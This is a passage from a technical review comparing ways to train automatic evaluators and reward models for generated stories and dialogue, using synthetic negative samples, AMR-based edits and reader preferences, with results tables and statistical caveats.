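The evidence for plot damage itself is stronger on WritingPrompts, where the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.71 even though the plot-based set had only about half as many training texts as the rule-based one. No single manipulation accounted for the rise. With one left out at a time, the correlation was still 0.65 without reordering, 0.67 without repetition, 0.68 without substitution and 0.69 without contradiction.

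Plot damage also helped when the evaluator scored an unfamiliar kind of story. RoBERTa trained on filtered ROCStories had a correlation of 0.60 on WritingPrompts, against 0.17 with UNION's rules. When trained on WritingPrompts and tested on ROCStories, the figures were 0.26 and 0.12. Oddly, the evaluator trained on short stories did better on WritingPrompts than on ROCStories, where it had 0.56. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that generators of the time wrote such poor long stories that both people and evaluators could easily recognise them. This would have raised the correlation, since half of the test stories were human and half came from GPT-2.

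### An independent test

*DeltaScore* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the released versions of UNION and the plot-based evaluator only on machine-written stories, 120 short and 80 longer, from six generators including GPT-3. On ROCStories, the plot-based evaluator had a Kendall correlation of 0.33 with human ratings of coherence, compared with 0.13 for UNION. On WritingPrompts, UNION had the higher correlation, 0.22 compared with 0.06. With 80 stories, 0.06 cannot be distinguished from no correlation.

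The plot-based evaluator therefore failed on the collection where it had previously done best. The cause is unclear, and could be the absence of human stories, the newer generators or the different questions raters were asked. Whatever the cause, negative samples made with BART gave no lasting advantage on long stories.

Xie and colleagues also found a use for damage that looks nothing like a generator's mistakes. Their method trains no classifier. It measures how much less probable a story becomes, according to a language model, after a program has damaged it:

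$$\text{DeltaScore}(s) = \log p(s \mid c) - \log p(s' \mid c).$$

Here $s$ is the story, $s'$ is its damaged copy and $c$ is the title or prompt. The assumption is that damage causes a larger drop for a better story, so a large drop indicates quality. Shuffling the words gave Kendall correlations with coherence of 0.42 on ROCStories and 0.56 on WritingPrompts, the highest in the comparison. In earlier trials, shuffling also did better on coherence than subtler damage, in which ChatGPT rewrote stories to violate common sense.

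Xie and colleagues suspect that the shuffled copy corrects for a story's length and rare words, which affect its probability regardless of quality. This shows that synthetic damage can be useful without being realistic, but it does not refute the second view, which concerns training data.

### Replies that stay on topic

Dialogue researchers had a similar complaint about using random replies as negative samples. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, argue that an evaluator trained on them learns to check whether a reply shares the conversation's topic. Topic is a poor guide to the quality of real systems' replies, because most of those replies are on topic, including the bad ones.

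Gupta and colleagues looked for other errors in replies from generators, replies that retrieval systems had selected from existing conversations, and misleading replies written by people. They describe seven kinds of error: wrong people or things, wrong times, contradictory or irrelevant details, words that belong to the other speaker, failure to address what was said, an unsuitable tone or purpose, and poor language. For example, a job applicant who is asked what salary they expect might answer, "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary," which is on topic but is something the employer would say.

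Their mask-and-fill method starts with a sentence that suits the conversation, such as the true reply. A program blanks out at least two parts of it, and a version of GPT-2 fills the gaps using a different, randomly chosen conversation as context. In their example, someone asks whether a guest enjoyed the stay at a hotel, and the altered reply says the guest enjoyed "the marriage". Most of the original wording remains, so a check for shared vocabulary would not catch the mistake.

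Keyword-guided generation produces a whole new reply. GPT-2 first learns to write replies from a conversation and a few keywords. To make a negative sample, the program gives it keywords from the conversation being answered and the text of a different one. For a question about how long it took someone to get a license, GPT-2 receives the keyword "license" and a conversation about visiting a park, and writes, "We will bring our license and documents." In a variant, the program replaces about half of the keywords with related words, such as "christmas" with "easter", so the negative sample shares the subject without necessarily repeating the words.

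Both methods could accidentally produce a good reply. For mask-and-fill, Gupta and colleagues stop GPT-2 from restoring the blanked words and divide the probability of the ten words most closely related to them by 100. They also discard sentences with fewer than two content words and results that differ too little from the original. Annotators then looked for acceptable replies among 500 negative samples of each kind. They found three from mask-and-fill, four from keyword-guided generation with related words, five among random replies, and ten among replies retrieved for their similarity to the conversation. Even the misleading replies written by people included two acceptable ones.

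The next table shows results for evaluators built on BERT. The hard test uses misleading replies that annotators wrote for *DailyDialog++*, Sai and colleagues' collection, and the random test uses replies from other conversations. The last column gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them from generators. Each evaluator was trained on an equal mix of random replies and the kind named in the table, except the one trained only on random replies.

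| Negative samples | Accuracy, hard test | Accuracy, random test | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies only | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.31 |
| True replies altered by rules | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 |
| Retrieved similar replies | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.35 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.36 |
| Keyword-guided, with related words | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.40 |
| Misleading replies by annotators | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.37 |

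The new methods raised accuracy on the hard test by more than nine points and lowered it on the random test by at most one point. Training on annotators' replies gave even higher accuracy on the hard test, but this approach had an advantage because people had written the test replies under the same instructions.

The rules, which swapped names, pronouns and numbers or negated sentences, helped least on the hard test but led to the second-highest correlation with the ratings. At 0.39, it was too close to the 0.40 for keyword-guided replies to establish an order, though keyword-guided replies had a clearer lead in Pearson correlation, 0.38 to 0.32. Gupta and colleagues suggest that generators often contradict themselves or get facts wrong, and that such rules imitate these errors well. If so, the rules succeeded because they resembled real failures, as the second view would predict, even though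 they were as crude as UNION's.

The result also shows that a negative sample can be hard to detect without resembling the errors generators make. Evaluators trained on annotators' replies did best on other replies by annotators, but those trained on keyword-guided replies did slightly better on the output of real systems. Gupta and colleagues think people have trouble reproducing machine errors, such as replying as the wrong speaker.

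A stronger language model can imitate the annotators directly. *Pneg* (Lee, Park et al., 2022) gave GPT-3 examples of misleading human replies and asked it to write more, then trained BERT on the results to pick the true reply out of six. When the wrong replies were misleading, BERT chose correctly 94% of the time, compared with 86% after training on mask-and-fill replies and 95% after training on annotators' replies. Drawing the examples from nine conversations worked nearly as well on this test as drawing them from 9,259. But adding GPT-3's own replies to the small set of examples lowered accuracy from 94% to 90%.

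The improvement did not carry over to random wrong replies, where GPT-3's negative samples and random ones both gave about 87% accuracy. On PersonaChat, a second collection, GPT-3's replies raised accuracy on the hard test from 32% to 68% but lowered it on the random test from 82% to 77%. Lee and colleagues list this loss among the limitations of their method. Their results show that GPT-3 can write negative samples that are difficult in the same way as the annotators' samples. They did not test agreement with human ratings, so they do not show whether the resulting evaluator is a better judge of generated replies.

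Researchers still use this approach. *DRE* (2025) prompts a language model to write irrelevant replies that borrow words from the conversation, then trains small evaluators on both these and good replies. Annotators accepted over 98% of a sample of 1,200 good and bad replies.

### Editing the meaning of a conversation

Some failures appear only over several turns, as when a chatbot says it loves a film and later says it hates it. To train evaluators of whole conversations, researchers had mostly created negative samples by shuffling the utterances of human dialogues or swapping in utterances from elsewhere. In *DEAM*, Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) consider these edits too crude to represent the subtler failures of newer chatbots. Their method changes the meaning of what the speakers say, then uses a language model to put the changed meaning into words.

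The method uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links show how they are related. For "Have you watched Sesame Street?", the central node is the act of watching. It links to "you" as the watcher and to a broadcast programme named Sesame Street, and a mark shows that the sentence is a question. The graph leaves out word order and most grammatical detail.

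A version of the language model T5 converts each conversation into such graphs. A program then changes the graphs, and a second version of T5 turns them back into sentences. If the program replaces the concept "watch" with "listen", T5 writes "You listen to Sesame Street?", adding the "to" that a simple word swap would have left out.

The program makes four kinds of change, which Ghazarian and colleagues illustrate with the same conversation:

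- For a contradiction, it copies part of a graph to a later point and reverses its meaning. A speaker who likes Oscar the Grouch and finds him realistic later hates him and says he "doesn't seem realistic".
- For an inconsistent reference, it replaces a pronoun with another pronoun or a noun from the conversation. "He was one of my favorite character" becomes a statement about "they", although only Oscar has come up.
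- For irrelevance, it moves a concept from another utterance into a place where it doesn't fit, as with "listen". Because the concept comes from the same conversation, the topic changes little.
- To reduce engagement, it removes questions, the most detailed utterance or smaller details. One speaker asks why Oscar is green, and the other answers that he was once orange. Without the question, the answer comes from nowhere.

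The researchers trained RoBERTa on human conversations and altered copies of them, then compared its scores with human ratings of coherence. The FED test set has 125 conversations, 41 between people and the rest between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku or Meena. The DSTC9 test set has 2,200 conversations between people and dialogue systems. The table gives Spearman correlations for the same classifier trained on different negative samples, including versions of DEAM with one kind of change left out.

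| Negative samples | FED | DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three older methods that shuffle or replace utterances | 0.29 to 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| DEAM, all four changes | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| DEAM without contradictions | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| DEAM without inconsistent references | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DEAM without irrelevance | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| DEAM without reduced engagement | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Because the classifier is the same throughout, the gains over the older methods come from the negative samples. The gain on FED is large, but the estimate is imprecise. With 125 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0.32 to 0.60. On DSTC9, the estimate is much more precise, but the gain is only 0.04 or 0.05, and a correlation of 0.19 is too weak for judging individual conversations.

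On FED, each kind of change helped, and even the weakest incomplete version did slightly better than the older methods. Leaving out reduced engagement, a fault that shuffling and swapping do not imitate, hurt performance the most. On DSTC9, leaving out inconsistent references made no difference. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that this is because its conversations contain few references of the relevant kind.

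As with stories, the choice of classifier had a large effect. When the researchers trained each older evaluator in its original form on the same human conversations, the correlations on FED were 0.10, 0.13 and −0.36. Using RoBERTa as the classifier with the third method raised its correlation from −0.36 to 0.32, a much larger difference than the one between 0.32 and DEAM's 0.47.

AMR has its own drawbacks. The graphs omit tense and often lose the difference between active and passive voice, so T5 has to predict both. "He was really hated in 2012" became "He really hated in 2012", an error that none of the manipulations was meant to introduce. Only the negative samples are converted this way, so RoBERTa could learn to recognise traces of the conversion as well as the intended errors.

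*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) took some of its negative samples from collections of human dialogue without rewriting them. It still shuffled utterances to teach coherence, but it also used a model to rate how well each answer fitted its question, and selected conversations with low average ratings as negative samples. These conversations contain no traces of editing, but their labels are only as reliable as the model that rated the answers, and their faults are those of people rather than chatbots.

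To see whether their four changes covered real failures, Ghazarian and colleagues examined 50 poorly rated conversations from FED and DSTC9. The changes matched most of the common faults, but not replies that made no sense, which the researchers thought would require outside knowledge to imitate. Like UNION's error count, this check covers only systems of its period. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues more broadly that the usual dialogue benchmarks contain replies unlike those of current generators, so researchers have been optimising evaluators for faults that no longer matter much.

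## The third view: learn what readers prefer, not what errors look like

Corruption rules and damaged plots are both based on the idea that a bad text contains mistakes. Researchers who hold the third view think this leaves out most of what separates a good story from a mediocre one. They argue that a story can avoid every listed error and still be dull, and that people rarely make these errors even though their stories differ widely in quality. They conclude that an evaluator trained only to detect errors cannot rank two competent stories.

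Some direct evidence supports the premises. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of human stories in which Reddit users had preferred one story to the other. Many of the losing stories felt dry or were confusing, and only a few had grammatical errors or incoherent plots. The winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, such as a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents through absurd politeness, but none of UNION's corruption rules imitates the lack of a good joke.

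The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, however. UNION learns to score every human story near 1, regardless of its popularity, but small differences between those scores could still reflect readers' preferences if careless writers tended to be both incoherent and dull. *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 22,887 pairs of human stories, one popular and one unpopular in each pair. UNION scored the popular story higher in 48.7% of pairs, and Ghazarian and colleagues' plot-based evaluator did so in 53.1%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

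### Ranking stories by upvotes

Chen and colleagues' own evaluator, StoryER, learns from Reddit upvotes. The researchers took stories of 200 to 800 words from the forum behind WritingPrompts. They paired stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories that answered the same prompt and had a vote total of zero or less. This produced 116,971 pairs. People wrote all the stories and no program altered them, so the main version of StoryER uses no constructed errors.

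A second dataset covers the reasons for readers' judgements. The researchers chose which aspects of a story to ask about by running a program that finds groups of words that often occur together in readers' comments. From these groups they named ten topics, including endings, characters, humour and new ideas. None of the ten is an error such as repetition or contradiction, although the forum's comments lean towards stories that people liked. Crowd workers then rated stories on three to five aspects each and explained their ratings, which gave 28,099 rated comments. The other 17,849 are existing Reddit comments that one model sorted by aspect and another rated by tone, so almost 40% of the ratings are model predictions.

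StoryER is a version of Longformer that returns a preference score between 0 and 1, along with aspect ratings and written comments. If $s_{\text{high}}$ and $s_{\text{low}}$ are its scores for the popular and the unpopular story, the loss for the pair is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \max\{0,\; m - s_{\text{high}} + s_{\text{low}}\}, \qquad m = 0.3.$$

Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.2, while scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give none. RUBER uses the same form of loss but compares a true reply with a random one, whereas here both texts are real attempts at the same task.

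The data matter much more than the loss. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with popular stories labelled 1 and unpopular ones 0, it picked the popular story in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the ranking loss. Learning the aspect ratings and comments at the same time helped a little more than the ranking loss did, since StoryER was 71.1% accurate without them.

The table compares StoryER with the evaluators trained on errors. The first column of figures shows accuracy on the popularity pairs, and the rest show Spearman correlations with human ratings.

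| Evaluator | Popularity pairs | Human stories, WritingPrompts | Human horror stories | Machine stories, enjoyment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNION | 48.7% | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Plot-based evaluator | 53.1% | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| StoryER | 73.9% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| StoryER with synthetic negatives | 70.4% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The popularity pairs favour StoryER, because Chen and colleagues chose its training pairs in the same way. The ratings of human stories are a more independent test, but an easy one. Eight people rated each story, and the researchers kept only the stories on which raters disagreed least, which probably raised the correlations.

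The test of enjoyment is the most relevant to the third view. Chen and colleagues generated 400 stories and kept 200 that raters had mistaken for human writing, which removed those with obvious errors. Among these stories, StoryER's scores had a correlation of 0.34 with readers' enjoyment (95% confidence interval about 0.21 to 0.46). UNION's scores had essentially no correlation with enjoyment.

StoryER did poorly on the coherence test, which reuses stories that Ghazarian and colleagues had collected. It had learned from stories written by people, few of which were incoherent. Its scores also suited Reddit better than fiction in general. Unpopular WritingPrompts stories averaged 0.35, while excerpts from a collection of books averaged 0.29 and fairy tales 0.23, about the same as stories spoiled by UNION's rules (0.24). Chen and colleagues suspect that a different style of writing distorts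 the scores.

### Combining preferences with spoiled stories

The last row of the table shows a version of StoryER that also learned from spoiled stories made with the methods of Guan and Huang and of Ghazarian and colleagues. Its training asks for three levels. A popular story should score above an unpopular one, and an unpopular one should score above a spoiled one. With $s_{\text{neg}}$ as the score of the spoiled story, the loss becomes

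$$L = \max\{0,\; m - s_{\text{high}} + s_{\text{low}}\} + \max\{0,\; m - s_{\text{low}} + s_{\text{neg}}\}.$$

If the three stories score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the two parts are 0.1 and 0.2. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would bring both to zero.

This raised the correlation with coherence from 0.19 to 0.75, about the same as the plot-based evaluator's. Accuracy on popularity fell by 3.5 percentage points, and the correlation with enjoyment of machine stories fell from 0.34 to 0.27. Both may have fallen because three levels now share the range from 0 to 1. The average gap between popular and unpopular stories shrank from 0.23 to 0.13. Even so, the combined evaluator did far better on preference than either evaluator trained on errors alone. Synthetic errors and reader preferences thus supply different information, and a developer can train on both.

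### StoryReward and its mostly constructed preferences

Later work applies the same idea to reward models. A reward model scores a language model's output, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to select its best answer. In *STORYALIGN*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing reward models choose between stories, then trained their own, StoryReward.

Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 items, each with a premise and four stories. The reward model scores all four and is correct if the preferred story has the highest score, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers made two kinds of item:

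- In 624 items, language models wrote all four stories. Four other language models then ranked them. Where these rankings largely agreed, in 394 items, people checked the combined ranking, and the researchers kept it if an annotator couldn't decide. Where the rankings disagreed, people ranked the stories themselves.
- In 509 items, one story is a human story from WritingPrompts and three are by language models. The researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm this. They had started with 600 items and dropped the 91 about which annotators were unsure.

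The assumption behind the second group is questionable. In the 600 items, annotators apparently never recorded that a machine story was better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found no advantage for human stories when readers rated 100 stories from WritingPrompts and 100 from recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who had written them. The average creativity rating was 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The machine stories in StoryRMB come from somewhat older models, but asking annotators to confirm an expected answer probably also made them more likely to agree.

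GPT-4o, the best existing model in the main comparison, chose the preferred story 66.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% for Grok-3 and 56.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Specialised reward models scored between 15% and 50%. Several were below chance because they tended to score machine stories above human ones, and an evaluator that always did this would get all 509 items in the second group wrong. An evaluator that always picked the human story in that group and guessed elsewhere would be right about 59% of the time, so high accuracy on StoryRMB only partly measures taste.

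StoryReward learned from roughly 100,000 pairs from four sources. To test the first three sources, Xia and colleagues replaced them one at a time with an equal number of pairs in which a larger model wrote the preferred story and a smaller model wrote the rejected one.

| Source of pairs | Number | Preferred story | Rejected story | Accuracy without this source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readership | 6,000 | Human story with more readers | Similar human story with fewer readers | 73.9% |
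| Rewriting | 30,000 | Human story | The same story, altered by a language model | 69.9% |
| Guided writing | 10,000 | Machine story based on a human text | Machine story based on the title alone | 72.8% |
| Model judgements | About 50,000 | Machine story that a language model preferred | The other machine story | Not tested |

Only about 6% of the pairs record readers' choices. Most of the others are constructed, and the rewritten stories are a modern form of negative sample. A language model alters a character's motives, breaks a link between cause and effect, or changes only the ending, but leaves most of the story intact. The results are meant to be readable but flawed, as negative samples should be under the second view.

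Some of the rewriting instructions, however, are to improve the text. One is to make the prose more evocative and poetic, and another is to make a passage more vivid by adding characters' inner conflicts. The results are still labeled as worse than the original in the training data. Xia and colleagues checked 20 samples to test the assumption that human stories are better, too few to show how often such labels are wrong.

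StoryReward training raised the language model Qwen3's score on StoryRMB from 53.5% to 75.0%, and Llama's from 24.3% to 61.4%. Removing the rewritten stories lowered the Qwen version's score more than removing either of the other two sources, but the rewritten stories were also the largest source tested. For each of the three sources, the loss was about 0.2 percentage points per thousand pairs removed. The rewritten stories therefore helped in this experiment, but there is no sign that each one helped more than a pair based on readership.

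Xia and colleagues first used human continuations directly as the preferred texts, but a model trained that way scored below 30%, close to guessing. They think it learned superficial differences between human and machine language, so they switched to the guided stories and had a language model write both stories in each pair.

They also tested StoryReward at selecting stories. Llama wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. People ranked the Qwen version's pick above each of five other reward models' picks in 68% to 75% of cases, and below them in 14% to 26%. This is better evidence of usefulness than the benchmark, because all the stories came from one generator and people ranked every one. But they didn't compare it with GPT-4o, the strongest of the existing models on StoryRMB.

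Another result in the paper complicates the claim that existing methods perform poorly. An established way of prompting a language model to rate stories picked the preferred story in 94% of the items with only machine stories and 54% of those with a human story. Overall, it scored about 76%, slightly above StoryReward's 75%. Part of this agreement may be circular, because language models helped decide which machine stories counted as best.

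### Asking a language model without special training

A general language model can score stories without being trained on either deliberately damaged stories or reader preferences. DeltaScore, an early example, damages a story and measures how much the probability the model assigns to it falls. Xie and colleagues also used it to test whether such damage can capture dullness.

In one test, ChatGPT rewrote stories to be blander, because an interesting story was expected to lose more probability than one that was already bland. The resulting score correlated with human ratings of interestingness at only 0.04 on ROCStories and 0.10 on WritingPrompts. The probability of the unaltered story did better, at 0.20 and 0.18. Shuffling the words worked better still, but in trials with the language model OPT, even that method correlated less with interestingness than with coherence. The correlations were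 0.30 and 0.44 on ROCStories, and 0.32 and 0.39 on WritingPrompts. These results support the third view's claim that interest is harder to measure than coherence, at least with these methods.

Developers now more often ask a language model directly which of two stories is better. The early results were mixed. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which the judgements of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 barely correlated with those of experts on tests of creative writing. The experts agreed only moderately with one another. Another 2024 study measured psychological depth and found an average correlation of 0.51 between the judgements of language models and those of people, reaching 0.68 for empathy.

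LitBench tests whether language models can pick which of two human-written stories got more upvotes on Reddit. Fein and colleagues collected 2,480 pairs, all posted after 2022, and asked models to explain a preference and then choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the upvotes in 73% of pairs and GPT-4.1 in 70%, while small open models agreed in 58% to 60%. Training models for this task on 43,827 older pairs raised accuracy to 78%, even in models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

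The best of these trained models gives each story a separate score. If $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected stories, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^{+}-r^{-})}}.$$

The fraction is the model's estimated probability that readers prefer the first story. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred story scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Unlike StoryER's loss, this one never reaches zero, so training continues to widen the gap between the scores. Training a model to write out its reasons before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%.

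Other tests have given lower figures. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, introduces 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in eight genres. After a filter had removed texts with serious errors, trained annotators rated the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. Fourteen language models, including OpenAI's o3 and a reasoning version of Claude 4 Opus, chose the preferred text in 53.9% of pairs on average. Four reward models that directly return a score averaged 52.7%. The paper concludes that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors. Proponents of the third view make the same criticism of UNION.

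That conclusion is plausible, but the data don't fully support it. The texts were supposed to be similar in length, yet the preferred English texts vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so many pairs can't be closely matched. In the results table, two reward models have identical English figures in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper also contrasts the weak averages with 81.8% for reward models that reason before choosing, but that is the best such model's result in English. The average for all three, over both languages, is about 65%.

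Newer reward models have improved only modestly on such tests. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six public models and found accuracies of 57% to 70% on LitBench and 53% to 59% on another benchmark of writing quality. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which came with people's written critiques, and it reached 70% and 65%. Training on the same preferences but without credit for good critiques gave 67% and 62%, so learning from readers' reasons as well as their choices added about three points on each benchmark.

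Language models can also favour machine-written stories. In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, an open model gave the machine stories a perfect average of 5.00 for creativity, originality and several other qualities, so those scores cannot rank the stories. Its scores for the human stories varied more, but their Kendall correlation with readers' ratings was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The experiment used only one judge, so the result may not hold for stronger models. Most of the other judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

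Judges do better when the question is more descriptive, since identifying a story's tone is easier than deciding whether the story is good. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a language model labelled 100 stories for features such as completeness, genre, tone and whether they followed the prompt. It agreed with people 89.9% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (91.6%).

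### Objections to learning from preferences

Researchers who favour synthetic errors can reply that upvotes are a poor measure of quality. A story that appears early has more time to collect votes, and some topics attract more readers. The two stories in each StoryER pair share a prompt, which controls for topic but not for when the stories appeared. Fein and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the later story won, and balanced them so that longer stories won as often as shorter ones.

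These controls made a difference. A small reward model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% on LitBench. One trained with that rule but without the balancing reached 70% and strongly favoured longer stories. Even with both controls, preference data can contain its own shortcuts. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people upvote for personal and social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

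Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2020. Upvotes are free but exist only for texts on certain websites. Careful judgements still cost money. Xia and colleagues spent about $10,000 on annotation and the software for it, or almost $9 for each item in StoryRMB. Written critiques are scarce for the same reason, so Li and colleagues used them for only a fifth of their pairs.

The most serious warning comes from ADEM, an evaluator trained to predict people's ratings of dialogue replies. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which introduced ADEM, reports that its scores tended to stay near the average. It was trained with squared error, which heavily penalizes extreme scores that are wrong. ADEM also had trouble with unfamiliar dialogue systems. When the researchers left one system's replies out of training, the Spearman correlation was 0.36 on the full test set but only 0.03 on that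 system's replies. For another system, the figures were 0.41 and 0.19. Some of the drop may come from comparing a correlation across all systems with one within a single system, which is usually lower.

ADEM learned from human ratings, but *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) found that simple changes to a reply could leave it with a high score that people would not have given it. The researchers also searched a collection of replies for those that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. People rated 250 of these top choices 1.9 out of 5 on average, and most of the replies were so bad that annotators had no preference among ADEM's top five.

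ADEM is older than BERT, but Fein and colleagues' more recent reward model only narrowly passed a similar test. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. People chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the best of the untrained judges on human-written stories, did no better than chance on this test.

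## Whether evaluators recognise errors they were not trained on

Negative samples cover only the errors their designers thought to include, and a new generator may fail in other ways. If an evaluator has learned something general about quality, it should detect at least some kinds of bad text missing from its training data. Researchers check this by training an evaluator on one kind of negative sample and testing it on another.

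### Random and misleading replies

The main test collection for dialogue is DailyDialog++, which Sai and colleagues built from everyday English conversations. Annotators wrote good replies until each of the 19,071 conversation excerpts had five. They also wrote five misleading replies for 11,429 of the excerpts, reusing words from the conversation, as in the earlier example about pushing up the window. Two more annotators checked each misleading reply and changed or removed any that were acceptable or borderline.

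Sai and colleagues used the collection to test several evaluators, including their own, DEB. DEB is a version of BERT trained first to tell true replies from random ones on about 650 million Reddit exchanges, and then on DailyDialog++. BERT+DNN trains only a small network on top of BERT's unchanged representations. RUBER-Large is an enlarged version of RUBER's reference-free part. The table shows how accurately each evaluator separated good replies from random replies and from misleading ones, where guessing would give 50%.

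| Evaluator | Negative samples in training | Accuracy, random replies | Accuracy, misleading replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Misleading | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| BERT+DNN | Misleading | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| BERT+DNN | Both | 73.9% | 86.6% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | Misleading | 64.0% | 90.5% |
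| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |

After training on random replies, DEB accepted 87.9% of the good replies but rejected only 45.6% of the misleading ones, which people had written to be wrong. Its accuracy of 66.8% is the average of these two rates, and makes DEB look better at this task than it was. One would expect this result from an evaluator that mostly checks whether a reply shares the conversation's topic or vocabulary.

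More data of the same kind did little to improve BERT's accuracy on misleading replies. Before any training on dialogue, BERT was 72.7% accurate on random replies and 58.1% accurate on misleading ones. Training on the Reddit exchanges raised its accuracy by more than 11 points on random replies but by less than two on misleading ones.

Training on misleading replies alone caused the opposite problem. BERT+DNN reached 87.7% on new misleading replies but only 60.5% on random ones, which are supposed to be easier. It had apparently learned what was peculiar to the annotators' replies. It may have relied on the reuse of words from the conversation, which random replies lack, or on length, since the misleading replies average 13.8 words and the good ones 10.1. Sai and colleagues tested neither explanation. DEB kept most of its accuracy on random replies, probably because it had already seen hundreds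 of millions of them on Reddit.

DEB did best after training on both kinds, with 88.7% and 92.7%. So the model could detect misleading replies, and had failed earlier for lack of examples. When Sai and colleagues added the misleading replies for just 100 conversations, 500 replies in all, the share that DEB caught rose from 45.6% to 70.9%. This helps a developer who knows which error to add, but it is little evidence about errors that nobody has noticed yet, because the same annotators wrote the training and test replies.

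The vectors that DEB computes for replies help to explain the change. Sai and colleagues measured how tightly a set of vectors $V$ clusters by averaging each vector's cosine similarity to the set's mean $\bar{v}$:

$$\text{conicity}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \cos(v, \bar{v}).$$

A value near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. After the Reddit training, the value for the good replies to a conversation was 0.89. Adding random replies lowered it to 0.59, but adding misleading replies lowered it only to 0.74, so DEB represented the misleading replies as more similar to good ones than the random replies were. After training on DailyDialog++, the values for the two mixed sets were 0.37 and 0.35, while the value for the good replies alone was still 0.86.

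An evaluator also cannot learn to recognise damaged word order from random replies, because those are ordinary human sentences. DEB accepted 69.3% of good replies after a program jumbled their words, and 60.0% when the words were in reverse order. Success on one unfamiliar error did not predict success on another, since BERT+DNN rejected every reply that a program had reduced to its nouns but accepted 80.4% of the reversed replies. DEB accepted 60.1% of the noun-only replies.

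Even random replies, an error DEB was trained on, were harder for it to detect in conversations from datasets it was not trained on. Its accuracy on these replies was 82.7% for Twitter conversations, 78.6% for PersonaChat and 62.7% for Holl-E, a collection of conversations about films. A random reply in Holl-E comes from another conversation about films, so its topic is less useful for detecting the error.

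Recent evaluators easily detect text that belongs to something else entirely. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports that in a competition to write minutes of meetings, 45 of 91 sets of minutes by GPT-4 were attached to the wrong meetings by mistake. These minutes scored much lower on almost every measure, including simple ones that count shared words, so passing such a test requires very little understanding. *DRE* found that large language models used as judges handled misleading replies better than small trained evaluators did, but had difficulty when several different replies were all good.

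### Removing one of UNION's rules

The two kinds of bad reply in DailyDialog++ differ in many ways. Guan and Huang ran a narrower test on stories. They retrained UNION without one of its four corruption rules and measured its Pearson correlation with human ratings separately for each type of error. The test set for each type contains the same 19 reasonable stories and 23 to 61 faulty ones.

| Training | All 400 stories | Repeated plots (24) | Poor coherence (38) | Conflicting logic (61) | Chaotic scenes (23) |
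|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rules | 0.369 | 0.694 | 0.514 | 0.457 | 0.674 |
| Without repetition | 0.317 | 0.474 | 0.531 | 0.432 | 0.656 |
| Without substitution | 0.312 | 0.703 | 0.419 | 0.447 | 0.585 |
| Without reordering | 0.230 | 0.655 | 0.508 | 0.351 | 0.539 |
| Without negation alteration | 0.330 | 0.667 | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.518 |

Without the repetition rule, the correlation on repetitive stories fell from 0.694 to 0.474. With only 43 stories, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.50 to 0.82 and about 0.20 to 0.68. These overlap, but both correlations use the same stories, so the difference between them is estimated more precisely than the overlap suggests.

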